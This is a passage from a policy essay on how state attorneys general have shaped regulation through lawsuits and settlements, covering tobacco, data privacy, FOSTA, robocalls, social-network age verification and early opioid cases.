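The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' latest count, *Broken Promises to Our Children*, puts state spending on preventing tobacco use and helping people quit at $728.6 million in fiscal 2026. That is 3.4% of what the states collect from the settlement and tobacco taxes combined, and less than a quarter of what the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. The GAO's 3.5% isn't comparable because it leaves out the taxes. Only Maine spends the recommended amount.

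The title of that report is a little unfair, since the agreement contains no promise to spend the money on prevention. The states had sued to recover what they'd already spent on sick smokers, so they could reasonably use the money for schools. But the attorneys general had also presented the lawsuits as a way to protect children, and by that standard the spending record is poor. The later opioid settlements restricted spending partly for this reason.

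### Tobacco bonds

Some states didn't want to wait for annual payments, so they sold bonds and pledged future settlement money to repay them, which is called securitization. The state gets cash now, and investors take on the risk that the tobacco companies will pay less than expected. Fifteen states had raised about $16 billion this way by 2005, often to close a budget gap.

The risk became obvious in 2003, when smokers won a class action over "light" cigarettes and an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion. The company had to post a $12 billion bond to appeal, which threatened its ability to make its April payment to the states. Tobacco bonds lost 20% of their value. California canceled a bond sale, and New York completed its $4.2 billion sale only by promising to cover any shortfall from general revenue. Illinois's supreme court later threw out the verdict.

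Scott Harshbarger, attorney general of Massachusetts at the time of the settlement, later said that many of those involved had never expected states to become "addicted to the tobacco money" (quoted in Dreveskracht, 2014, *Forfeiting Federalism*). He had a point, because the payments fall when cigarette sales fall. But they also rise by at least 3% a year for inflation, and analysts expected sales to shrink by about 2% a year, so the dollar amounts could keep growing slowly even as people quit. In 2003 the payments came to less than 1% of revenue in every state except Mississippi. From 1998 to 2008 all but five states raised their cigarette taxes, which they would have been unlikely to do if they were trying to protect sales. The states had a much stronger interest in keeping the companies solvent than in keeping people smoking.

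### A tax that no legislature passed

The price rise probably did more to reduce smoking than anything else in the settlement, but it's also the hardest part to defend as the outcome of a lawsuit.

Damages normally compensate for something the defendant did in the past. These payments continue forever and depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell now, so Viscusi and Hersch call them a tax in disguise. A company that owes a fixed sum for old misconduct can't easily raise its prices to cover it, because a rival without the debt would undercut it. But a charge on every new pack from nearly every manufacturer goes straight into the price, so the smokers whom the companies had allegedly deceived ended up paying it. Sloan and Trogdon report in a working paper that average prices rose by 73 cents right after the settlement, compared with a cost that Viscusi then put at 62 cents (the 40 cents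 above is his later figure).

Viscusi also doubted that the states had lost money. He had estimated that each pack of cigarettes saved the country 32 cents on balance, mostly because smokers die before drawing much of their pensions. Mississippi's lawyers called this kind of argument ghoulish.

The advertising rules also skipped the steps required of a federal agency, which must analyze a major regulation's costs and benefits and let the public comment. A handful of attorneys general and company lawyers settled the terms in private. Politics seems to have influenced how they divided the money as much as medical costs did. New York had 15.2% of the smoking-related medical costs and California 8.6%, yet each got 13.0% of the payments. Washington State, whose attorney general led the talks, got about 40% more than it would have if payments had matched each state's share of the costs.

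Private lawyers also profited from the settlements. Mississippi's received $1.43 billion, equal to 35% of the state's settlement, and Florida's received $3.43 billion. The states had hired them without competitive bidding, which made it easy to reward political allies. By 1998, members of Congress were proposing to cap the fees (Cohen, Meltz and Killian, *Tobacco Litigation*, 1998).

The most serious charge is that the settlement protected the companies it was supposed to punish. Derthick calls the result a cartel. A new manufacturer that had never deceived anyone still had to join the settlement or put money in escrow, even if it had invented a safe cigarette. Limits on advertising also tend to favor well-known brands, and they save companies the money they would otherwise spend to match each other's advertising.

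The market data show little harm to competition. Economists measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The cigarette industry scored 3,327 in 1998 and 3,336 in 2005, even though two of the four largest companies had merged in between. Philip Morris had 49% of the market in both years. Viscusi and Hersch conclude that there is no firm evidence of harm to competition, though they add that such steady shares could mean the settlement had frozen the market. Makers of cheap generic cigarettes did gain market share, so if the settlement created a cartel, it didn't fully shield the large companies from competition.

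### The replies

Defenders of the lawsuits say that the attorneys general acted because legislatures wouldn't. John Coale, one of the private lawyers, said that Congress was "not doing its job". The facts support this argument better for Congress than for state legislatures. In 1998 most senators voted to end debate on the McCain bill, but it still died. States, however, were setting their own policies. By 2000 New York taxed cigarettes at $1.11 a pack and Virginia at 2.5 cents, and several states had adopted strict limits on where people could smoke. Virginia's legislature could have raised its tax but chose to go easy on an industry that employed its voters, and the settlement raised prices there anyway.

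Voters elect most attorneys general and can remove them. *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization*, a law review article, argues that critics should ask "compared to what?", because if states couldn't bring such cases, class action lawyers and advocacy groups still would, and they answer to no voters. This is a good argument for having an attorney general in charge of a lawsuit, but it is weaker for tobacco than for most cases because private lawyers working for a share of the winnings prepared much of the litigation. It also doesn't apply to smokers in other states, who paid more after Mississippi's settlement but couldn't vote against its attorney general. Voters also couldn't judge the final deal before it was signed, about three weeks after the November 1998 elections. Viscusi and Hersch say that some states had held back because the subject was politically sensitive.

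Court approval is a limited safeguard because the judge reviewing a settlement hears from two sides that both want it. Smokers and future competitors were not parties to this one. No court ever decided after a full trial whether the states' main claims were valid, and rulings against a state made little difference to its payment. Iowa received about 90% of the amount implied by its share of medical costs, even though its case had been dismissed. Alabama received 108% by the same measure, although it never sued. Its attorney general, Bill Pryor, opposed the lawsuits in print, and his office had advised that a tobacco tax was a matter for the legislature.

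Congress could have overridden the settlement under its power to regulate interstate commerce. The Cato Institute's *Tobacco and the Rule of Law*, written for members of Congress in 2001, urged them to do so. They didn't, but their inaction is weak evidence that they approved of the settlement. The agreement barred the signing companies from supporting such a bill, and 46 states were receiving money under it. Smokers and small manufacturers had the most reason to object, but they had little influence in Washington.

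In 2009 Congress passed a tobacco law that restricted advertising, giving the advertising rules the democratic backing they had lacked in 1998. The law left the states' payments unchanged, and Congress has never voted separately on them. The state legislatures that passed the escrow laws came closest to doing so, but they knew that refusing could cost them their share of the money.

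## Why have privacy settlements not led to a federal privacy law?

Congress passed a tobacco law about ten years after the states settled with the cigarette makers. Attorneys general have been suing companies over personal data since the early 1990s, but Congress still hasn't passed a general privacy law. Federal law protects some kinds of data, including medical records, bank records and information that websites collect from young children. Protection for most other data depends on state law and on what companies have promised in settlements.

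### Breach notices

In the 1990s, most companies that lost customers' data did not have to tell those customers, so the customers couldn't watch for fraud and careless security cost the companies very little. California passed the first law requiring notice, which took effect in 2003. *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (Citron, 2016) credits the law to Joe Simitian, a state legislator who had the attorney general's support.

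The law's effect outside California became clear in February 2005. ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, had sold personal records to identity thieves who posed as legitimate businesses. It first notified about 35,000 Californians, because only California required notice. Attorneys general in other states asked why their residents had not been told, and ChoicePoint soon agreed to notify about 110,000 more people across the country.

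Other legislatures then copied California. Every state now has a notice law, according to *Settling Data Protection Law* (Dishman, 2021), but there is still no general federal one. A company with customers in every state has to notify people in every state, so the fifty statutes together work as a national standard.

Attorneys general have had to work out what breach-notification laws mean. California's law, for example, requires notice "without unreasonable delay", and the state sued the health insurer Kaiser for allegedly taking four months. For two of those months, Kaiser had known who some of the affected people were. In 2014 it agreed that after any future breach it would notify people as it identified them, without waiting for its investigation to end.

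Breach notification laws also help attorneys general find cases. Many states require companies to report a data breach to the attorney general as well as to customers, and the office can then investigate whether poor security caused it.

### What the companies agreed to

Dishman compared the terms of many of the resulting settlements, including the first four below. The payment in the fifth comes from Fortune (2022).

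| Settlement | What went wrong | Main requirements | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Street View, 2013 | Camera cars collected data from unsecured Wi-Fi networks | Privacy program with an employee in charge; staff training; public campaign on securing Wi-Fi | $7 million |
| Target, 2017 | Hackers stole payment card data in 2013 | Security program; encryption; separation of parts of the network; reports to the chief executive and board | $18.5 million |
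| Uber, 2018 | Hackers took data on riders and drivers in 2016, and Uber hid it for about a year | Password and encryption rules; breach response plan; hotline for reporting misconduct; quarterly security reports to the board | $148 million |
| Equifax, 2019 | Hackers took data on nearly 150 million people | Rules for fixing software flaws; annual security report to the board; staff training | $575 million, including $175 million for the states |
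| Google location tracking, 2022 | Google kept recording locations after users thought they had turned tracking off | Clearer notices when users change a location setting; a page explaining what Google collects | $391.5 million |

The Target, Uber and Equifax settlements share a framework that the states took from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It requires the company to put someone in charge of a written security program, look for risks, adopt safeguards against them and test whether the safeguards work. The states also required particular safeguards, such as encryption, whereas an FTC order would typically let the company choose its own "reasonable safeguards."

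Uber settled with the FTC and with all fifty states over the same breach, about a month apart, so the two orders can be compared directly. The FTC's order lasts twenty years and came with no payment to the agency, while the states' order lasts ten years and came with the $148 million payment. Uber had kept the breach secret, so it makes sense that the states' order also requires a lawyer to decide after each new breach whether Uber must notify customers, and to put the decision in writing.

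Many state laws require "reasonable" security without saying much about what that means, so company lawyers look at what other companies have agreed to in settlements. By that measure, a reasonable company has a written security program and a named person running it. It assesses its risks regularly, encrypts sensitive data, fixes known software flaws, trains its staff, plans for breaches and keeps its board informed. These terms don't bind a company that hasn't settled, but a company that skips most of them will have trouble calling its security reasonable.

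States keep raising the standard of data security they expect from companies. In May 2026 California sued the genetic testing company 23andMe over a 2023 breach. Attackers had used passwords stolen from other websites to get into about 14,000 accounts, then exploited a flaw in a feature for finding relatives to reach the data of nearly 7 million people. According to the California Attorney General (2026), 23andMe never checked whether customers were reusing stolen passwords, even after a well-publicized breach at a genealogy site that it had encouraged them to join. If a court rules on that claim, it will test the state's authority in a way the multistate settlements did not. Dishman found that, as of 2021, no company in those cases had made the states prove their authority in court.

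### Cambridge Analytica

Better security would not have prevented the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, because Facebook had let outside apps collect information about their users' friends. A political consulting firm obtained data on millions of people without their permission. In 2019, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and made it set up an independent privacy committee on its board. Users later won $725 million in a class action.

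Most states did not settle their Cambridge Analytica claims until August 2026, as part of a much larger agreement with Facebook's owner, Meta, over harm to children. Meta agreed to pay 46 states and two territories $459,293,017.80 for those claims, including $11 million to Virginia, according to its attorney general. The total is less than a tenth of the FTC's fine, which came seven years earlier.

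In return, the states gave up all their claims over the scandal, including any based on facts they don't yet know. Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, objects that this also ends the District of Columbia's cases against Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, just before more witnesses were due to testify. Kint runs a trade association for publishers, some of whom are in disputes with Meta, but the objection is fair. Although broad releases are normal in settlements, this one closed off one of the last chances to learn what Facebook's executives knew.

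### Do attorneys general make privacy norms?

Citron argues that state attorneys general often set a privacy rule first, and that companies, other states and sometimes the FTC then adopt it. She says scholars had overlooked these offices by concentrating on Congress and the FTC. She requested records from attorneys general across the country and interviewed four of them, along with current and former staff from thirteen states.

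The privacy policy is one example of a rule that state attorneys general helped establish. In 2001 ten of them investigated DoubleClick, an advertising company that tracked people across websites without clearly telling them. The FTC had dropped its own inquiry because DoubleClick hadn't broken any promise. The states argued that the secrecy was unfair in itself, and DoubleClick agreed to publish a policy, let people opt out and undergo annual audits for three years. In 2003 California's attorney general proposed the first state law requiring websites to have a privacy policy, and the legislature passed it.

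A second example concerns phone apps. In February 2012 California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, persuaded the six companies that ran most of the app market to show users an app's privacy policy before they installed it. The share of free apps in Apple's store that had a policy rose from 40% in September 2011 to 84% in June 2012. Citron also credits Harris's warning letters, published guidance and lawsuit against Delta Air Lines, but these can't explain the increase because they all came after June 2012. The February agreement could. It worked the way the tobacco settlement did, by reaching the few companies that controlled the market. (Citron discloses that she has advised Harris since 2014, on other privacy issues.)

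Critics of rulemaking by settlement say that the terms are vague, arrive late and get little checking afterward. Vagueness is the weakest of these complaints. Even Dishman, who criticizes the process, thinks state settlements are clearer than the FTC's because they name specific safeguards. The bigger problem is that each settlement has slightly different requirements, and a small company may have to search several attorneys general's websites to find them all.

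The delays in reaching settlements are harder to defend. Target settled four years after its breach, and Home Depot settled in 2020, six years after its own. A company can redesign its whole network in that time, so the safeguards a settlement requires may already be standard practice when it takes effect.

Weak monitoring is probably the most serious problem. The FTC has permanent staff who can monitor a company for twenty years. A multistate group forms for one case, and each attorney general then has to enforce the settlement separately. The settlement usually lasts about five years. Many of these settlements are informal assurances rather than court orders, so a company that breaks one usually pays nothing unless a state sues again and wins. Google promised the states a privacy program in 2013, and in 2022 it paid forty of them to settle claims over location tracking.

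The public also has little say in privacy settlements, as with the tobacco settlement. Dishman points out that the states, unlike the FTC, don't have to publish a draft settlement for comment.

As Citron argues, attorneys general create norms, but those norms are strongest where a state law backs them, because a law also binds companies that no state has sued.

### Floor or ceiling

State lawsuits have prompted Congress to act on privacy before. In the late 1990s, attorneys general sued banks for sharing customers' financial data without telling them. Peter Swire, President Clinton's chief privacy adviser, told Citron that the attorneys general "are why Congress adopted the financial privacy provisions" of a 1999 banking law. But the banks badly wanted that law because it let them merge with insurers and brokerages. The privacy rules were a small part of it, and they left states free to adopt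 stricter ones.

A general privacy law would have to resolve two disputes that the 1999 law avoided. One is whether people can sue companies themselves or must rely on the government. Democrats have mostly wanted private lawsuits, and Republicans have mostly opposed them. The other is preemption, or whether the federal law would prevent states from setting stricter rules. Attorneys general want states to keep that power. Companies have little reason to support a federal law that preserves it, since they would have to follow that law as well as every state's. A law that barred stricter state rules would give companies a single set of rules, but states with stronger laws would lose them.

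In 2015, when Congress was considering a federal notice law, 47 attorneys general signed a letter opposing preemption of their states' notice laws. The states now have many more privacy laws to defend. California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, giving people rights such as seeing their data, deleting it and stopping its sale. By June 2026, twenty states had comprehensive laws.

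Congress came closest to passing a federal privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws and, after a delay, let people sue over some violations. But Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it protected people less than the law in her home state of California, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill, thought its enforcement was too weak. The full House never voted on it.

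In 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, proposed the American Privacy Rights Act, which similarly traded preemption of state laws for private lawsuits. Both parts of the compromise lost the bill support. Fifteen attorneys general asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Biometric Update's *AG coalition tells feds to keep its hands off state-level privacy laws*. House Republican leaders disliked the private lawsuits, and the committee canceled its vote that June.

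The latest bill, the SECURE Data Act, drops the compromise. Republicans introduced it in April 2026, and it would largely override state privacy laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Among a Dozen States Opposing Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce it, so individuals could not sue under it.

Sixteen attorneys general and two state agencies opposed the bill in a June 2 letter to congressional leaders, *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026). They objected that it would let companies keep data indefinitely. Twelve states require companies to obey browser signals that opt a person out of data sales on every website at once, but the bill would not. A company would get 45 days to fix any violation before it faced a lawsuit. The states could not collect civil penalties under the act, so they would lose most of the leverage that produces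 settlements.

The attorneys general also worry that the bill could displace state breach-notice laws, because it would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions. Their concern is reasonable. In 1992 the Supreme Court read similar words in a federal airline law very broadly and stopped states from enforcing the attorneys general's guidelines on fare advertising. California later lost its case over Delta's app because of the same law.

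The bill was still pending when they wrote. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again.

### How state success got in the way

The states' success changed who wants a federal law. People whose data leaks already get a notice, and many can already tell a company to delete their data, so they have less reason to press Congress than they did in 2005. Companies have more reason, because they now face twenty comprehensive state privacy laws, but they want a federal law that replaces those laws. Attorneys general might otherwise lobby for a strong federal law, but they spend much of their effort in Washington protecting the state laws they already have.

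The federal privacy bills would override state laws that attorneys general helped write and now enforce. This was less of a problem with tobacco, because the 2009 act took little power away from the states.

State success is only part of the explanation. Congress would probably be arguing about private lawsuits even if no state had ever passed a privacy law. Party loyalty also matters. Nearly all the attorneys general who signed the June letter are Democrats, although New Hampshire's John Formella is a Republican. Texas did not sign, even though it has a comprehensive privacy law and its attorney general's office actively enforces it. This suggests that having a law to defend is not enough to make a state resist preemption.

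## When have attorneys general moved Congress to pass a technology law?

Congress passed two technology laws after attorneys general asked it to act, one on online sex advertising in 2018 and one on robocalls in 2019, though it might have passed them anyway. An earlier campaign by attorneys general for children's safety on social networks led to agreements with MySpace and Facebook, but not to a federal law requiring the age checks that many of them wanted. On privacy, attorneys general have mostly asked Congress to leave state law alone.

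### Craigslist closes a section

Craigslist, the classified advertising site, had an "erotic services" section full of thinly disguised ads for prostitution. In November 2008 Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, and 42 colleagues announced an agreement with the company. The *Joint Statement* by craigslist, the attorneys general and NCMEC, a child-protection group, required anyone posting in the section to give a working phone number. Craigslist could then block the phone numbers of people who broke its rules. It also planned to charge a fee by credit card, and police could subpoena the card details. The fee was usually $5, according to the Los Angeles Times' *States want erotic ads off Craigslist*, and the proceeds were to go to charity.

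Section 230, a 1996 federal law, left the attorneys general with little legal power. It shields online services from most liability for content that other people supply. The law has an exception for federal criminal law, but at the time it had none for state criminal law, so a state could rarely prosecute a site over its users' ads. The sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, sued craigslist in March 2009 for facilitating prostitution, and a federal court ruled for the company.

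Public pressure worked better. Craigslist replaced "erotic services" with an "adult services" section in May 2009 and said it would review those ads by hand. In July 2010 two girls who said traffickers had sold them through the site published an open letter asking Craigslist to close the section. A month later Blumenthal and 17 other attorneys general made the same demand (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General, Joined By 17 Other States, Calls On Craigslist*, 2010).

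Craigslist closed its adult services section on September 3 and replaced the link with the word "censored". It gave no reason, so it is hard to judge how much the attorneys general influenced the decision. Blumenthal also credited victims, advocacy groups and public outrage. In a follow-up letter, described in *Attorney General Seeks Confirmation Of Craigslist Adult Services Closure* (2010), he warned that the ads might move to the site's personals section.

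They could also move to another site. That same month, 21 attorneys general asked Backpage, a rival classifieds site, to close its own adult section, according to the Maine Attorney General's Office. Backpage kept it open for more than six years.

### Backpage and the request to Congress

The states had worked around Congress on data breaches by passing their own laws. Washington State tried the same approach with sex advertising, making it a crime to advertise the commercial sexual abuse of a minor. Backpage sued, and in 2012 a federal judge blocked the law, partly because it conflicted with Section 230. After that, only Congress could give the states what they wanted.

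In 2013, 49 attorneys general, led by those of Missouri, South Dakota and Washington, asked Congress to amend Section 230, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Attorneys General send letter to Congress*. Fifty signed a second letter, *Amendment of Communications Decency Act* (2017). They proposed adding only a few words to Section 230, so that it would no longer block any state criminal law. The change would have exposed websites to prosecution under every state's criminal laws, including those on illegal gambling and, in some states, criminal libel.

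Congress did not change the law in the four years between the letters, but the evidence against Backpage grew. A Senate subcommittee investigated the company for 18 months, according to the Senate debate in the Congressional Record (2018). When Backpage refused to hand over documents, the Senate voted without dissent to enforce a subpoena in court, for the first time in 21 years. The subcommittee eventually got a million pages, which showed that Backpage had deleted words such as "schoolgirl" from ads and published the ads anyway. Yvonne Ambrose, whose 16-year-old daughter had been murdered by a man who found her on the site, testified in favor of a new law.

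The large internet companies also changed sides. They had long opposed any change to Section 230, but in November 2017 their trade group, the Internet Association, endorsed a revised bill. A Reuters report carried by Arab News (2017) called this a "sharp reversal". The Hill's *Internet companies announce support for revised sex-trafficking bill* noted that the endorsement came days after Facebook, Google and Twitter had appeared before Congress over Russian interference in the 2016 election. The companies may not have wanted a second fight, especially one that put them on the same side as Backpage.

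They also got concessions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Leaders, Sponsors of the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act Announce Agreement* says state criminal charges would have to match a federal crime, so companies would not face fifty different definitions of trafficking. A site would be liable only if it knowingly assisted, supported or facilitated trafficking. The same agreement gave attorneys general the right to sue in federal court. The House passed the final bill by 388 votes to 25 in February 2018, and the Senate followed in March by 97 to 2.

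The attorneys general deserve part of the credit because they spotted the gap in the law and kept asking Congress to close it. Blumenthal, by then a senator, co-wrote the Senate bill, and Heidi Heitkamp, a former attorney general of North Dakota, was one of its original sponsors. Blumenthal told the Senate that Section 230 had stopped him from taking action against craigslist years earlier. But the 2013 letter was not enough by itself. The Backpage investigation and the industry's change of position better explain why the bill passed when it did.

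### What FOSTA changed

The *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017*, known as FOSTA, lets states prosecute websites under state criminal law if the conduct would also break the federal law against sex trafficking. They can also do so if the conduct would break a new federal law against running a site with intent to promote prostitution, as long as prostitution is illegal where the site promoted it. Attorneys general can bring civil suits in federal court on behalf of their residents against anyone who violates the trafficking law, including sites that knowingly help traffickers.

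FOSTA did much less than the attorneys general had asked for. It left Section 230 in place as a defense against most other state criminal charges, and in 2019, 47 attorneys general asked Congress again for the broader change. *NAAG Supports Amendment to the Communications Decency Act* describes their letter.

Federal authorities seized Backpage, the site that had inspired FOSTA, on April 6, 2018, five days before the president signed the law. They charged the people who ran the site under older laws on racketeering and money laundering.

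Congress had told its auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to review the law's results after three years. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that by March 2021 federal prosecutors had brought only one case under the new crime's aggravated form, which covers promoting the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly contributing to trafficking. The defendant was the owner of cityxguide.com. Prosecutors had not sought restitution, and no victim had won damages under the new provision. One person had sought $26 million, but a court dismissed the case. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) reported that prosecutors had used the law only once, but GAO also mentions a 2019 case involving only the basic form of the crime, in which the judge acquitted the defendant on that charge.

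Justice Department officials explained to GAO that the law was new and did not apply to conduct from before April 2018, and that prosecutors were already winning cases with the older laws. Gretta Goodwin, who directed the GAO study, told Filter that it "may be premature" to call the law useless.

The GAO figures also leave out state prosecutions. The attorneys general had asked for the power to bring these, so the report can't show whether they used it much.

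GAO found that tips and evidence became harder for law enforcement to collect after the Backpage seizure and FOSTA. Many of the people running sites like Backpage moved them overseas, and buyers and sellers scattered across other platforms. GAO could not separate the effects of the seizure and the law because they came only five days apart.

Before the bill passed, the digital rights group EFF said that even the revised version would silence legitimate speech, and the ACLU (2017) still opposed it too. A website often can't tell whether an ad comes from a trafficker or from an adult working alone, so the safe choice is to remove both kinds of ad. Craigslist closed its entire US personals section two days after the Senate vote.

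Blumenthal had assured the Senate that sites offering safety information to sex workers would be protected, because the new crime requires intent to promote prostitution. That is a fair reading of the text, but the crime carries up to 10 years in prison, or 25 in its aggravated form, and few companies would run that risk for a section of their site that earns them little. *FOSTA in a Legal Context*, a study published by a sex workers' group, found that the law had rarely been used in court but had widespread effects on internet companies. Much of the law's effect came from companies trying to avoid prosecution under the power the attorneys general had requested. Sex workers said that losing these sites made their work more dangerous.

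### Robocalls

Almost no one defended robocalls, which are automated calls that usually play a recorded message. On August 22, 2019, attorneys general from all fifty states and the District of Columbia announced eight principles with twelve phone companies, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Leads 51 Attorneys General and 12 Companies* (2019), the companies promised to offer free call blocking, monitor their networks for robocalls and know who their customers were. They also agreed to investigate suspicious callers, help trace illegal calls and require the phone companies they contracted with to cooperate in tracing.

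The most technical promise was to authenticate calls. Scammers often "spoof" a number, meaning that they make a false one appear on the recipient's screen. The phone industry had developed a system called STIR/SHAKEN to catch this. It works as follows:

1. When someone makes a call, the caller's phone company checks whether that customer has the right to use the number being displayed.
2. The company attaches a digital signature to the call, which includes how confident it is in the number.
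3. The recipient's phone company checks the signature to confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered the number along the way.
4. That company can then mark the call as verified, or use the result to help decide whether to label or block it.

The signature verifies only the number, so a scammer who has legitimately rented one can still get a good signature. The system also works only on networks that carry calls as internet data, so older networks need a different method.

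Four months after the announcement, Congress passed the TRACED Act, which made call authentication a legal requirement. Kelley Drye's *Summary of the Pallone-Thune TRACED Act* explains that the act required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, to order them to adopt the technology within 18 months. The companies could not add a separate charge for it to customers' bills. The act also gave the FCC up to four years, instead of one, to pursue some violations.

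Congress was already working on robocall legislation when phone companies and state attorneys general agreed to their voluntary principles in August 2019, so the federal law does not appear to have grown out of that agreement. The Senate had passed its version of the TRACED Act on May 23, by 97 votes to 1. In June the FCC proposed its own rule requiring call authentication (Orrick, *State AGs and VSPs to collaborate on robocalls*, 2019), and in July the House passed a separate robocall bill by 429 to 3. By August the phone companies could see that a requirement was coming, so promising to authenticate calls added little to what they would have to do anyway. Pompan (2019), in *Anti-Robocall Principles Agreed to by Carriers and State AGs*, also points out that the companies were in some cases promising to continue what they already did.

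The principles may still have helped the House and Senate agree on a final text by showing that the big companies could accept the requirement. The House approved that text 417 to 3 on December 4, and the Senate followed by voice vote on December 19, according to the Social Security Administration's *President Signs S. 151*. With that much support, the bill probably would have passed without the principles.

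The letter that 54 attorneys general sent in March 2019, before the first Senate vote, is better evidence of their influence, but it supported a bill that senators had already written. The attorneys general's complaints and lawsuits had helped keep robocalls on the agenda, but millions of annoyed phone owners had helped too.

### MySpace, Facebook and age verification

In the mid-2000s, MySpace was the most popular social network in the United States, and parents worried that adults were using it to find children. In January 2008 the company agreed with the attorneys general of 49 states and the District of Columbia to make teenagers' profiles private by default, respond to complaints about inappropriate content within 72 hours, and let parents submit a child's email address so that nobody could use it to open an account. Texas refused to sign because the agreement did not require MySpace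 to verify users' ages. Facebook accepted similar terms that May.

Blumenthal and Roy Cooper, North Carolina's attorney general, also wanted age verification. MySpace agreed to set up the Internet Safety Technical Task Force to study it. Harvard's Berkman Center ran the task force, whose members included internet companies, child-safety organizations and firms that sold identity checks.

The task force reviewed about forty proposed technologies and, in its January 2009 report, declined to recommend that the attorneys general endorse any of them. A site can check an adult's name, address and date of birth against public records, but most children have no driver's license or credit history to match. Schools know their pupils' ages, but privacy law limits what they can share. A parent could vouch for a child, but the site would have to confirm that the adult was the parent. An adult who wanted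 to reach children could also pose as a parent and create a child's account. Collecting this information would also create privacy risks.

The report also questioned how the campaign described the danger. Its research review found that young people were more likely to face bullying, mostly from other young people, than sexual approaches from adults. In cases that led to sexual crimes, the victims were typically teenagers who knew they were meeting an adult for sex. Blumenthal objected that the report played down the threat from predators and relied on old research. He had a point about the research, because social networks had grown quickly and studies take years to publish. But newer data on predators would not have solved the problem of checking a child's age.

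The task force's report left the attorneys general with no technology to ask Congress to require. Court rulings were also discouraging. Congress had passed a law in 1998 that pushed commercial websites to check ages before showing sexual material harmful to minors, but courts blocked it on free-speech grounds, and the Supreme Court refused to revive it a week after the task force reported. Congress did pass a law in October 2008 that required sex offenders to register their online identities and let social networks check those identities against their users. It didn't require the networks to verify users' ages, an idea that has since returned in child-safety bills.

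### Why two requests became law

| | Sex advertising | Robocalls | Social networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attorneys general sought | Freedom to enforce all state criminal law against websites; Congress allowed it for trafficking and prostitution | Passage of an existing bill | Age verification, with no agreed method |
| Industry support | Large companies came around after changes; some startups still objected | Large phone companies accepted the main requirement | Companies accepted safety terms but not mandatory age checks |
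| Cost to Congress | No new spending, but objections from free-speech groups | Very little | A likely fight in court and checks on millions of users |
| State power | Grew | Survived | Not tested |

Industry support seems to have mattered most, but its effect is hard to separate from that of how narrow the bills were. Internet companies accepted FOSTA only after the Senate tied it to federal crimes, and they might have fought the version in the attorneys general's letter for years. Phone companies had an easier choice because engineers had already built the system Congress would require. The phone companies also knew who their customers were, whereas MySpace had no reliable way to tell a child from an adult.

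Both laws required little federal spending, and supporting them carried little political risk because few voters would have defended Backpage or phone scammers. Senators who supported FOSTA even opposed an amendment to fund prosecutions, since any change would have sent the bill back to the House.

Neither law took much power from the states. FOSTA gave them new powers, and the TRACED Act left them able to sue illegal robocallers. Attorneys general could therefore support both bills without worrying about preemption, which has divided them from the sponsors of federal privacy bills. They had more influence on FOSTA, which passed five years after their first letter, than on the TRACED Act, which both parties in Congress already wanted.

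## What did the opioid settlements change?

Federal law closely regulated opioid painkillers before any attorney general sued over them. The FDA approves the drugs and their labels, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers the companies that make, ship and dispense them. Distributors have had to report suspicious orders to federal officials since the early 1970s. In the tobacco cases, federal law had covered health warnings and some advertising, but no agency had settled authority over the cigarettes themselves. The attorneys general who sued over opioids mainly needed companies to follow existing rules.

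### Purdue's 2007 promises

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release opioid, in 1996 and played down the risk of addiction. In May 2007 it settled with 26 states and the District of Columbia over its marketing. It paid them $19.5 million, an average of about $720,000 each, and admitted no wrongdoing, according to the Arizona Attorney General.

The settlement required Purdue to look for doctors whose patients might be abusing or reselling the drug. Massachusetts Superior Court's *Consent Judgment* lists signs that sales representatives had to report, including waiting rooms with no seats left, prescriptions written in a car and an unusual number of patients paying cash. The reports went to Purdue's own lawyers, who would review the doctor's prescribing history. Purdue could then end its sales visits, offer the doctor more education or tell the authorities, but the judgment required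 none of these steps.

The states could see little of this. Purdue had to send them three annual reports with basic statistics and no doctors' names, though an attorney general could demand the names separately. The judgment banned only pay based "exclusively" on OxyContin sales, so bonuses could still depend partly on them. Representatives earned no bonus on doctors whom Purdue had told them not to visit, so they could lose money by reporting a doctor who prescribed a lot of it.

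There is some direct evidence that the program failed. In a 2015 settlement with New York, which had not joined the 2007 deal, Purdue admitted that its representatives had contacted doctors on its "No Call List", according to Pain News Network's *Purdue Settles OxyContin Lawsuit for $24 Million* (2015). The admission doesn't show how often this happened elsewhere.

Full compliance with the judgment would not have stopped the epidemic either. The judgment bound no other manufacturer, distributor or pharmacy, and Purdue made only a few percent of the country's opioid pills, although its pills were stronger than most. Opioid overdose deaths rose from about 18,500 in 2007 to 47,600 in 2017. Much of the later increase came from heroin and illegal fentanyl, which a program for monitoring doctors could do little about.

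### Cities and counties sue first

A second wave of lawsuits began in 2014. Cities and counties were paying for ambulances, jails and foster care, and local officials remembered that the states had kept most of the tobacco money. Thousands of these local governments hired private lawyers and sued. In December 2017 a judicial panel began sending the federal cases to one judge, Dan Polster in Cleveland, who eventually oversaw more than 3,000 of them. *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021) calls the litigation "the most complex civil action ever tackled by any American court".

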